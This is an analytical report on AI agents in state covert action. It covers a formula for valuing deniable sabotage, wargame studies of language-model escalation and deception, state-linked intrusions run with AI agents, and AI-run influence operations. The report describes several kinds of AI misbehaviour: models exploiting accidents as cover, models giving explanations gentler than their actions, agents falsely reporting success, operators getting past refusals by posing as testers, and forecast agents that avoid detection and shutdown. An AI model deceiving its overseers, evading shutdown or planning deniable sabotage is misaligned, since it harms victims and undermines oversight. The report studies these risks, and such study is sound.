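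Officials could try to estimate $\lambda$ from what a system chooses. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) similarly estimates the weights implied by the choices of eight language models in six roles in a simulated dispute over Greenland. The method needs situations in which the two objectives lead to different choices. A system with either objective might sabotage an enemy's bomb programme, but a system that turns down a profitable agreement because an ally would profit more probably has a relative objective.

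### What a hidden operation is worth

A simple way to value an operation is to subtract its expected cost from its expected gain:

$$V = pB - qC$$

The operation succeeds with probability $p$ and then brings a gain of $B$. With probability $q$, the victim or its allies blame the sponsor, who then loses $C$. If $p$ is 0.3, $B$ is 10 and $C$ is 20, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is $20q$, so the operation is worthwhile only if $q$ is below 0.15. Raising $q$ from 0.10 to 0.20 changes the operation's expected value from 1 to −1.

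The choice of objective affects $B$. An agent that maximises its country's lead may count the rival's whole loss, which could make $B$ equal to 10. An agent that maximises its country's welfare counts only the part that benefits people at home. If that part is 2, the operation is worthwhile only when $q$ is below 0.03, which few planners could guarantee.

An agent that did skilled work faster or left fewer traces would change the other numbers. Doubling $p$ to 0.6 would double the highest acceptable chance of blame, to 0.30. Operations that took less work would also be easier to run in large numbers at once. Suppose an agent runs ten operations like the one above, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of blame. The chance that investigators trace at least one is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. If the sponsor loses 20 only once, however many they trace, the ten together are worth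 about 17, compared with 1 for a single operation.

That result depends on two doubtful assumptions. Operations run at the same time are seldom independent, because a cluster of failures is a clue, as it was in the attacks on American water utilities. A victim is also likely to respond more harshly if it discovers ten operations than if it discovers one. An agent that ignored both problems would overestimate the value of large campaigns.

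Mistaken estimates are a further danger, because a small error in $q$ can turn a gain into a loss. An agent that compares hundreds of possible operations will tend to pick those whose odds it has overestimated, because overestimates make poor operations look good. This can happen even if the errors aren't systematic.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula $pB - qC$ leaves out the victim's suffering, except when a relative objective counts it as part of the gain. It also leaves out harm to third countries, so the losses that NotPetya caused around the world would matter to the sponsor only to the extent that they led to blame.

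The formula handles wrongful blame worse. If investigators accuse an innocent country, they become less likely to accuse the real sponsor, so $q$ falls and the operation looks better. The formula therefore rewards a false flag, and it gives no weight to the sanctions or air strikes that the innocent country suffers. A government might also object to this for selfish reasons, since a war between two other countries could easily damage its own.

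If other governments would also blame a country for the next unexplained failure when it had done nothing, with probability $r$, then the operation adds only $q - r$ to its risk of being blamed. With $r$ at 0.05, the highest acceptable $q$ in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.20. False accusations can therefore make real sabotage more attractive, because a country with a bad reputation has less to lose from it.

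The formula also omits the spread of possible responses, because $C$ is an average. $C$ is 20 when the response is certain to cost 20, and also when there is a 99 per cent chance that it costs 10 and a 1 per cent chance that it costs 1,010. Few leaders would treat the two cases as equivalent.

Planners can include some of these harms in the calculation. If the operation has a 20 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm to third countries, and a 5 per cent chance of causing wrongful blame that does 40 units of harm to the innocent party, each risk lowers the operation's expected value by 2. An operation with a 10 per cent chance of blame then falls in value from 1 to −3. But a system that serves one country's advantage has no reason to count harm to outsiders unless somebody tells it to.

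### Wargames with earlier models

The algebra shows what an objective favours, but a language model might not plan this way. Researchers have tested how models behave when they act for a state, mostly in simulated crises involving open force. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight "nation agents" into a simulated world for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each game, one model played all eight nations. Each nation had its own short history and goals, and some wanted to change the world order while others wanted to keep it. On every turn, an agent chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes.

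The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios, with ten games for each combination. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated early, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over a whole game. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario, which began without conflict. GPT-4 took no violent action in that scenario. About 7 per cent of the actions taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training were nuclear.

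Every model also built up its nation's armed forces, even though disarmament would have improved the nation's political stability and influence abroad. Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models equated military strength with security. If so, the models were pursuing something close to a relative objective without being explicitly told to. The nations' conflicting goals may have encouraged this, and the study did not fully test agents without such conflicts.

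*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts worked in 48 teams, each advising the US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately by simulating whole teams of advisers. The frequency with which GPT-3.5 chose an action was statistically indistinguishable from the experts' for 16 of the 21 actions. The newer models were less like the experts on this measure, with 10 such actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

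One of the 21 actions was "Clandestine/Special Operations", and GPT-4o chose it more often than the experts did. This is a rare direct result about hidden action, but the label covers commando raids as well as secret missions, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o chose it for its secrecy. The simulated advisers hardly argued with one another. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described all the advisers as "strict pacifists" or all of them as "aggressive sociopaths".

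Both studies show that a language model can choose to escalate on behalf of a state. But they tested models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Deception in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and gave them more room to deceive. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

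When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once a crisis neared or reached nuclear use, it did more than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 mostly showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and won six of eight. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

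The game also included accidents, in which the program made an action more severe than the model had intended. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. After one such accident, Claude reasoned that the accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". This is the closest the study comes to covert planning, because the model tried to exploit its opponent's inability to tell an accident from a deliberate act. Saboteurs rely on the same uncertainty when they pass damage off as a technical fault.

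No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The game's rules explain at least part of it. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, one side's gain was the other's loss, and a large enough lead ended the game. The game therefore gave the models a relative objective and rewarded escalation. The results show how the models behave under that objective, but not whether they would have adopted it by themselves.

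The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and included no covert action, so a losing player could bomb a base but not secretly disable it. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a current model can carry out the same act either openly or deniably, with the chance of blame varying from game to game. Such a test would show directly whether models respond to $q$ as the formula predicts.

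In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game, two models compete with limited knowledge of each other's moves. A model could launch a nuclear weapon with or without sending a message. All 46 launches came with a message, and in 48 per cent of them the model announced the launch outright. This is weak, indirect evidence against a general habit of concealment. A launch usually decided the game, so there was little left to hide, and the researchers note that the models may have had nothing else to write about.

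### Economic, intelligence and diplomatic choices

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the everyday work of a national AI system. It used four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire, that instructors had written for graduate students in the United States. In each round, every government or organisation chose one economic, one security or intelligence, and one diplomatic action from short menus. The instructors had graded each option on a six-level scale of severity. The researchers compared the students' choices with those of six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

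In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students from 25 per cent (Grok) to 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students escalated too, and each round seems to have had its own set of options, which may account for part of the increase.

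The models' explanations were much gentler than this trend suggests. About a third of them appealed mainly to stability and de-escalation, and hardly any spoke openly of weakening an adversary. An official who read only the explanations could miss the fact that the actions were getting harsher. (Another language model, GPT-4o, did the classification, and people checked only some of it.)

The study provides limited evidence about the effect of national objectives. In the published prompt, the model is a think-tank analyst who must decide for all the governments in the exercise, so it has no country of its own to favour. The prompt also requires both rounds in one answer, whereas the students discussed the results of the first round before they played the second. This difference could explain some of the fall in agreement. Solopova and colleagues report the choices by category and severity,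 so their results do not show whether the models preferred deniable actions to open ones.

### How much the prompt decides

Critics can fairly say that the researchers in such experiments got the behaviour they asked for. In one scenario in Payne's study, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, Payne told them that defeat would mean the end of the nation and that all options had to be considered. The games with deadlines also had the most frightening scenarios, and Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

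In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with eight nations to measure how much a prompt's wording affects escalation. They used a small model, Mistral-7B. When they asked it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, a drop of 57 per cent. The change added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature.

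Other work supports this. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier findings that models change their decisions when researchers reword a crisis prompt, or merely run it again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model the same fictional crisis in different languages and asks for one final decision. The model was less likely to choose a strike when asked in Japanese. In this crisis, the model's country is the only one with nuclear weapons and the enemy cannot retaliate. The cost $C$ is therefore close to zero, so any restraint must come from something other than the threat of retaliation.

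This objection refutes any claim that models have a fixed tendency to escalate. It is less reassuring about national AI systems, because a government would also write a prompt, which would contain national goals and an account of the rival's misdeeds. If 50 words can halve a model's escalation score, a different 50 words can presumably raise it. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that their game could not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. A government that saw its cautious system losing, as GPT-5.2 did in the games without deadlines, might well remove the cautious wording.

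### Whether models only imitate

Language models learn from human writing that includes histories of the Cold War and theories of deterrence, so a model that threatens a rival may just be continuing a familiar kind of text. Rivera and colleagues suggest something similar. They say that scholars have written more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that the models may have absorbed that imbalance, but they have not tested the idea. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to test theories of international relations, explicitly avoids claiming that the models behave as real states or leaders do.

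Payne replies that all three models in his study received the same Cold War setting and behaved very differently, whichever side they played. He adds that real Cold War leaders managed their crises without using nuclear weapons, so a faithful imitation would have been more careful. The differences between the models show that the setting alone didn't determine the outcome. The models could still have been imitating texts they were trained on, since their training differed and they may have drawn on different texts.

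Whether the model's answer is imitation matters little for judging danger. A national AI system that copied strategists would sometimes propose sabotage, because strategists have proposed it. But imitation makes it harder to apply results from one setting to another. A model that has read thousands of pages on nuclear deterrence may behave quite differently when deciding whether to disrupt a battery factory.

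### Forbidding the means

A government can also forbid sabotage while it sets the goal. This is the most practical objection, since the goal "advance our country's interests" doesn't require allowing every method. But forbidding an action is different from penalizing it. Suppose the government attaches a penalty of 5 to any act of sabotage. The operation in the example has an expected gain of 3, so the penalty rules it out even if nobody could trace it. If $B$ rises from 10 to 30, the expected gain is 9, and an untraceable operation is still worth 4 after the penalty. The penalty therefore fails to prevent sabotage when the stakes are high, which is when a government would most want it to work.

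GPT-5.2's behaviour in the nuclear games looks more like the result of a penalty than a ban, because it abandoned its restraint when a deadline made defeat certain. Claude often threatened all-out nuclear war but never chose it. Its 14 games are too few to show whether this reflects a ban or a very high penalty.

A list of priorities restrains a model less than a ban does. In the Taiwan game, the president's instructions were to protect American troops first, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalation. Adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire until fired upon. Lamparth and colleagues think the models were following the instructions, though with different intensity. The instruction to avoid escalation came last and seems to have had less influence than the others.

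Even a strict ban needs a workable definition. A rule against damaging foreign systems would still let an agent break in and study them, which is how sabotage begins. Researchers have started to build games that score legal risk and moral harm. One of these, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), gives six nation agents a choice of 30 actions. A good test of a ban would also need to check whether an agent reaches the forbidden result through permitted steps. A ban also fails if an agent exceeds its instructions, as some real agents have, or if somebody has secretly built another loyalty into the model.

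The governments most able to impose such a ban include some that have used sabotage themselves, so they may prefer to require an official's approval for each operation. That would put a person back in charge, but Rivera and colleagues warn that people who rely on a system's advice may come to follow it with little thought. An official who reads that the chance of blame is 10 per cent would have to judge whether it might really be 20, which in the example would turn a gain into a loss.

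## What AI agents do in state-linked intrusions today

In the state-linked intrusions that companies and governments have publicly described, people choose the targets and AI agents do much of the breaking in. Nearly all of these operations were espionage. They are good evidence of how quickly a small team can now enter many networks, but much weaker evidence about sabotage, because damaging a system takes more than getting into it.

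### Who decides at each stage

An intruder first studies the target from outside, then gets in, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw that the owner hasn't fixed. The intruder then moves through the network towards accounts with more privileges, sets up a way to return, and finally does what the operation was for, such as copying files or switching something off. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) divides this process into seven stages and argues that specialised AI tools can already complete all but the last with little or no help.

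People still make the decisions at the start of an intrusion and often at the points where the risk rises. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* describes two unconnected campaigns in which a person picks the targets and sets the goals, and a language model decides which commands to run.

In the smaller campaign, against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then showed no activity for two weeks. Then they installed an agent, which secured its foothold within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, the agent spread to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. Kaspersky, the security company that investigated, thinks the attackers spoke Chinese but has not linked them to a known group.

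### The documented cases

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first detailed case of a state-linked group using an AI agent for intrusions in November 2025. It had detected the campaign that September and named the group GTG-1002. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

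The operators told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people stepped in at four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from studying a system to attacking it. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had released no technical traces they could use to check its account.

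In September 2026, Anthropic reported on a Russian-speaking operator who targeted more than 20 organisations. The operator's language is weak evidence of a state sponsor, since many criminal hackers also speak Russian.

Most cases since then involve ARTEX, the Chinese-made tool that intruders probably used in the CIA breach. Its developer released it in July 2026 for testing networks with the owners' permission. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one. ARTEX then supplies a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides the intrusion among several agents. The developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

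The largest of these campaigns is the work of a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. In the 11 days from 17 October, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed follow-on activity at nine of the organisations, where the group installed a backdoor. CrowdStrike also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure includes break-ins that CrowdStrike infers with only moderate confidence.

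An intrusion could depend on stolen material that the operator supplied, even when the agent worked out how to combine it. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 export from the organisation's mail server, containing keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agent used the keys to read mailboxes and found connection settings in one user's sent mail. It then got into the internal network with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak.

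Microsoft attributes a separate campaign to Storm-0940, a group that it considers aligned with the Chinese state. In October the group broke into a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes a public FBI statement that the group tried to log in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's customers. Some accounts say the group gained access to that many.

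The case that appears most autonomous comes from Taiwan, whose digital ministry confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack in July 2026, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. In about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Infosecurity Magazine describes what appears to be the same operation in an article about China's state-linked hackers. When one route failed, another agent searched for more information and found a new one.

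On 4 December the New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were most likely behind several recent breaches of US government systems. The targets included the FBI's national crime database, the Agriculture Department and the system that CIA analysts used to study public information. Dnews' *NYT*, a Greek account of the report, says officials had become more confident about the Chinese link since the CIA breach came to light in November, but that the breaches may not have gone deep. The CIA system was unclassified, but security experts told reporters that a record of searches could show which countries and weapons the analysts were watching. President Trump responded, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Hindustan Times.

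Earlier that week, on 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about ARTEX and similar tools. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but gave no total. These incidents can't all count as state operations, because criminals use the same tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) describes an ARTEX user, apparently working for money, who also asked Claude to help find buyers for stolen data.

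| Case | Suspected sponsor | Targets | Known breaches | AI's share of the work | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | China | About 30 organisations | A handful | 80–90% of tactical work (Anthropic's estimate) | Chose targets and approved four to six major steps |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | China | 21 connected government systems | 85 accounts | "Near-autonomous", no percentage | Unclear |
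| Storm-0940, October 2026 | China | Hundreds of organisations | ConnectWise's backup service, no total | No estimate | Unclear |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | China | More than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, about 140 estimated | No estimate | Chose targets and gave instructions at decision points |
| US agencies, reported November and December 2026 | China ("most likely") | At least five agencies | At least five agencies | No estimate | Unclear |

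The table probably exaggerates China's share of all such operations. Western companies and governments investigated most of these cases, and they are unlikely to publish what their own side does with similar tools.

### How autonomous the agents are

The "80 to 90 per cent" figure depends on what one counts, and it does not show that the AI was nearly in charge. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard sends up to 40 commands an hour, while the AI agent ARTEX could exceed 1,500. If the two worked side by side at those rates, the agent would send 97 per cent of the commands, even if the person had chosen every target and decided what to steal. The number of decisions that people keep and their ability to stop the operation are better evidence of who is in charge.

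Google's threat researchers reported in September 2026 that they had not yet seen attackers "deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild", though they had seen operations that came close. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one in which agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems by themselves. But a person, probably a criminal, had set the agents' goal, written their instructions and broken into the cloud system they ran on. Google also caught a Chinese-linked espionage group trying to use Google's Gemini model to design an automated attack framework, and shut down the group's accounts while the group was still building it.

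Google published this before the Vapor Panda campaign and the news of the American breaches, but those cases don't clearly contradict it. A person directed Vapor Panda's agents throughout, and nobody has said publicly how much the intruders in the American systems delegated to AI. Rohit Nambiar, one of Google's researchers, said in the autumn that there was still no evidence of attacks without a human in the loop.

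Some of this activity is also becoming harder for researchers to observe. GTG-1002 used a model that Anthropic hosted, so Anthropic could detect the group and reconstruct its work. Vapor Panda relied mainly on open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and may have run them on its own machines, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* suggests. If so, no developer could have monitored the group's use of the models, and investigators know the operator's instructions only because they recovered transcripts. In the Taiwanese case, investigators could not identify the model the agents used. Google could also have missed a more autonomous operation.

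### From access to damage

A spy can benefit from almost any successful intrusion. If an AI agent attacks 200 ministries and companies and fails at 60, the emails from the other 140 are still useful. A saboteur usually needs to get into one particular factory or substation, so a high success rate elsewhere doesn't help if the agent fails there.

After breaking in, the saboteur still has most of the work to do. They must first get from the office network to the machines they want to sabotage, which may be on a separate network. Then they must learn how those machines work together, find a change that does the intended damage and test it, ideally on similar equipment. The builders of fast16 needed this kind of detail about the engineers' simulation software. A language model may provide a lot of general information about the equipment, but not how one plant's engineers wired it together years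 ago.

An agent might find such details in stolen documents. Dubber and Lazar imagine a system whose sponsor has told it to disrupt an election. It learns from the electoral commission's internal files that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote, so it deletes the electronic rolls and their backups eight days before. Knowing the printing date lets the agent do this damage, and the attack would achieve much less if the commission printed the rolls a month ahead. Making a turbine fail in a way that looks like wear would need far more knowledge and testing than deleting files.

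The saboteur also has to choose when to act, and may need to wait. Many experts believe Chinese groups are already breaking into the networks of critical services so that they could disrupt them in a war. Some of the apparent espionage in the table could therefore be preparation for sabotage, but such access is only useful if it stays hidden for months or years.

A few of the recent intrusions disrupted services. The attack on the Agriculture Department interrupted the systems it uses to pay farmers, according to Flash.gr's *NYT*, but it is unclear whether the intruders intended this. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that the European Commission chose to take its staff platform and medical reimbursement system offline after hackers used ARTEX to break in. Such choices are becoming harder to avoid, because defenders may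 have to shut a system down even when they can't tell whether an intruder is there to spy or to sabotage. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who says that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to shut down a working system may still take an hour.

The most direct public claim of AI-assisted sabotage comes from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In November he said Iran had used a Chinese model in the cyberattacks that cut off refrigeration in French supermarkets. He gave no evidence that a model was involved, and Chinese state media denied the claim, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a weak source. Without better evidence of a model's role, the attacks are a poor guide to what AI agents can do.

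### Speed, intensity and control

The recent intrusions offer only partial evidence on whether AI agents ease the subversive trilemma, the trade-off Maschmeyer describes between speed, intensity and control, because the intrusions were espionage.

AI agents clearly make intrusions faster. The FBI says that some attackers went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that ARTEX allows people "with minimal technical expertise" to attack several targets at once, as The Vanguard USA reports in *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). But Maschmeyer measures speed as the time until the final effect, which a spy achieves soon after getting in, while a saboteur still has to study and test.

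As for intensity, agents clearly help an operation reach more systems. CrowdStrike, quoted in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026), thinks agents let one operator use more techniques against more targets than manual work would allow. It counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over, though better detection may explain some of the rise. None of the documented cases shows that agents make the damage to any one target more severe.

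Control seems to have got worse, at least with ARTEX. It puts its own name in files and accounts, and its trial and error fills the victim's logs with hundreds of entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) says researchers at the security company Check Point found that ARTEX's agents sometimes reported successes that had not happened. The same article reports that 1,465 computers were exposing an ARTEX control console to the internet. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents for a month by leaving decoy systems for them to attack.

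So the attackers gained speed and breadth but lost much of their ability to stay hidden, as the trilemma predicts. This is weaker confirmation than it looks. ARTEX's developer built it for authorised tests, where there is little reason to hide, so the noise may be specific to that product and fixable by someone else. Vapor Panda's operator was already asking the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's detection software. Any agents that did stay hidden would also be missing from the evidence.

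A faster agent could also help a careful saboteur without removing the trade-off. If an agent did ten weeks of preparation in one, the saboteur could strike nine weeks earlier or spend those weeks on testing and keep more control. Extra testing might have caught the programming mistake in the 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid, but it would probably not have kept NotPetya from spreading.

The Vapor Panda campaign also suggests that when AI is used for sabotage through many small operations, those operations may be easier to expose if they share a controller. One controller ran all the attacks, so once investigators had found it, they could connect operations that might each have passed for an isolated break-in. CrowdStrike published its findings within two weeks of the first attack. A saboteur could use a separate controller for each target, but would lose some of the convenience of running everything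 from one place.

### Forecasts of fully autonomous agents

Some researchers expect agents that won't need an operator. They use the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) for a system that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Researchers who described HACCAs in 2026 think one would need five abilities besides hacking: running its own computers, coordinating many copies of itself, obtaining money and computing power, avoiding detection and shutdown, and improving its own methods.

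A government could provide the computers and the money, but investigators might trace any link between the agent and its sponsor. A government that wants to hide its role therefore has a reason to let the agent manage alone. This is one of the better arguments for expecting states to delegate more than they do now. However, a sponsor can't call back an agent it has no link to, and the same researchers expect the fear of escalation to keep restraining governments.

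They suggest 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when HACCAs become feasible. The guess extends two trends, in which the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubled every seven months and their cyber abilities doubled every eight. They call this extrapolation naive, and it is sensitive to the doubling time. By May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting a doubling time of about four months for one such measure. An ability five doublings away would take 40 months to arrive if each doubling took eight months, and 20 if each took four.

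The forecast's bigger weakness is that the tests measure only whether a model can finish a task, while a covert operation also has to stay hidden. The noisy agents of 2026 suggest that finishing tasks and staying hidden may not improve at the same pace.

Dubber and Lazar offer no date, but they argue that the separate AI tools already exist and that building one military agent from them is mainly a matter of integration. This probably underestimates the difficulty. If each of seven stages works 90 per cent of the time, all seven work in a row only about 48 per cent of the time. An agent that can try each stage twice succeeds about 93 per cent of the time if the attempts are independent, but failed attempts fill the victim's logs. The stage that matters most for sabotage is the last one, deciding what to do inside the target and doing it, and Dubber and Lazar concede that it remains the weakest.

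They also argue that governments will aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of mass disruption puts pressure on an adversary. A government might also want a "dead hand", an agent that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the country's leadership or cuts the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal especially to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. But it could deter only an enemy who knew about it and believed it still worked, and announcing it would prompt the enemy to search for it. Hidden access also tends to disappear when the victim replaces equipment or fixes a flaw, so the owner could never be sure the threat was still real.

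Both groups of researchers want to slow the spread of these tools, but the copies of ARTEX still in circulation show how difficult that is. The HACCA researchers also propose that companies check who is buying computing power and access to models. Such checks could hinder criminals, but they would not affect a government with its own data centres and an open-weight model. Criminals can also get around them by stealing access. Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then using the stolen keys to run the search for more.

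Detection has better evidence behind it for now. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects fast, methodical agents to trigger decoys, and Amazon has recorded some doing so. Decoys would become less useful if attackers learned to build more patient agents.

The HACCA researchers recommend that governments deploying their own agents include emergency shutdown mechanisms and require senior officials to approve high-risk operations. The approval rule would keep a person responsible for choosing sabotage, but only in countries that adopted it. A hidden shutdown command also makes the agent vulnerable, because a victim who found it could turn the agent off.

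Dubber and Lazar's proposal for manual backups depends least on guesses about future AI. Ukraine's grid engineers and some Minnesota towns switched to manual operation without needing to know who had attacked them or whether an AI agent was involved. But manual backups require trained staff and spare equipment every year, and small utilities like those in Minnesota often struggle to afford even basic security.

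## Covert influence operations run with AI

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change what people in another country believe or do while hiding who is behind it. It needs content, false identities that post the content, distribution to an audience, and an effect on that audience. AI has made content and false identities much cheaper to produce but has helped less with distribution. The companies that exposed such operations in 2025 and 2026 did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

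Governments ran influence operations long before they could use chatbots. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US military used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to spread doubt about Sinovac, a Chinese vaccine. A Reuters investigation, carried in Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), exposed the campaign. Reuters identified at least 300 of the accounts on X, according to South China Morning Post's *US military sowed disinformation to undermine trust in Chinese vaccines*. Democracy Now! quotes a senior officer who told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." It is unclear how many Filipinos the campaign dissuaded from getting vaccinated, partly because many already distrusted vaccines after a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine.

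A current AI model could write the posts for such a campaign in minutes. The Pentagon would still need accounts that Filipinos read.

### Content and false identities

Much of the recent evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ban operators' accounts and publish what the operators did with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The agency changed its politics to suit whoever paid it, and Anthropic found no government directing it. Most articles drew little visible engagement.

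Russian state media used AI much like an extra sub-editor. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election. When Claude marked some claims as unverified, an operator told it to drop the warnings. People still chose the topics and the political line, but AI let one employee produce much more.

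AI's ability to produce text quickly matters less to influence operations than it seems, because copying existing articles takes even less effort. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that operators in Russia promoted with ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One article on migration was published under the name of an Australian professor of food science.

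An influence operation can continue after an AI model refuses to help it. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says the model refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report clearly about the same campaign. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on the operators' own machines.

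Operators can use AI to invent a person as easily as to write an article, but they don't always need it. No Bell, a probably Russian operation, published articles in Africa under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph seems to show a law student from St Petersburg.

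AI makes more difference when the false identity has to hold a conversation. People working for an exiled Iranian opposition movement used an agent built on Claude that read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then held live political conversations with his contacts in his style. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to an AI agent. No state is known to be behind this operation, but a state could copy the method.

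Keeping fake accounts online is harder, because platforms look for new accounts that behave alike. A Turkish company that sold an election-manipulation service in Malaysia gave each of its roughly 1,000 fake X accounts a warm-up period and regularly changed their internet addresses. It used Claude to build the software for this, so AI is making this easier too. But the campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, by the operators' count.

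### Distribution

An operator in the Russian network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each under a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six posts are a very small sample, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

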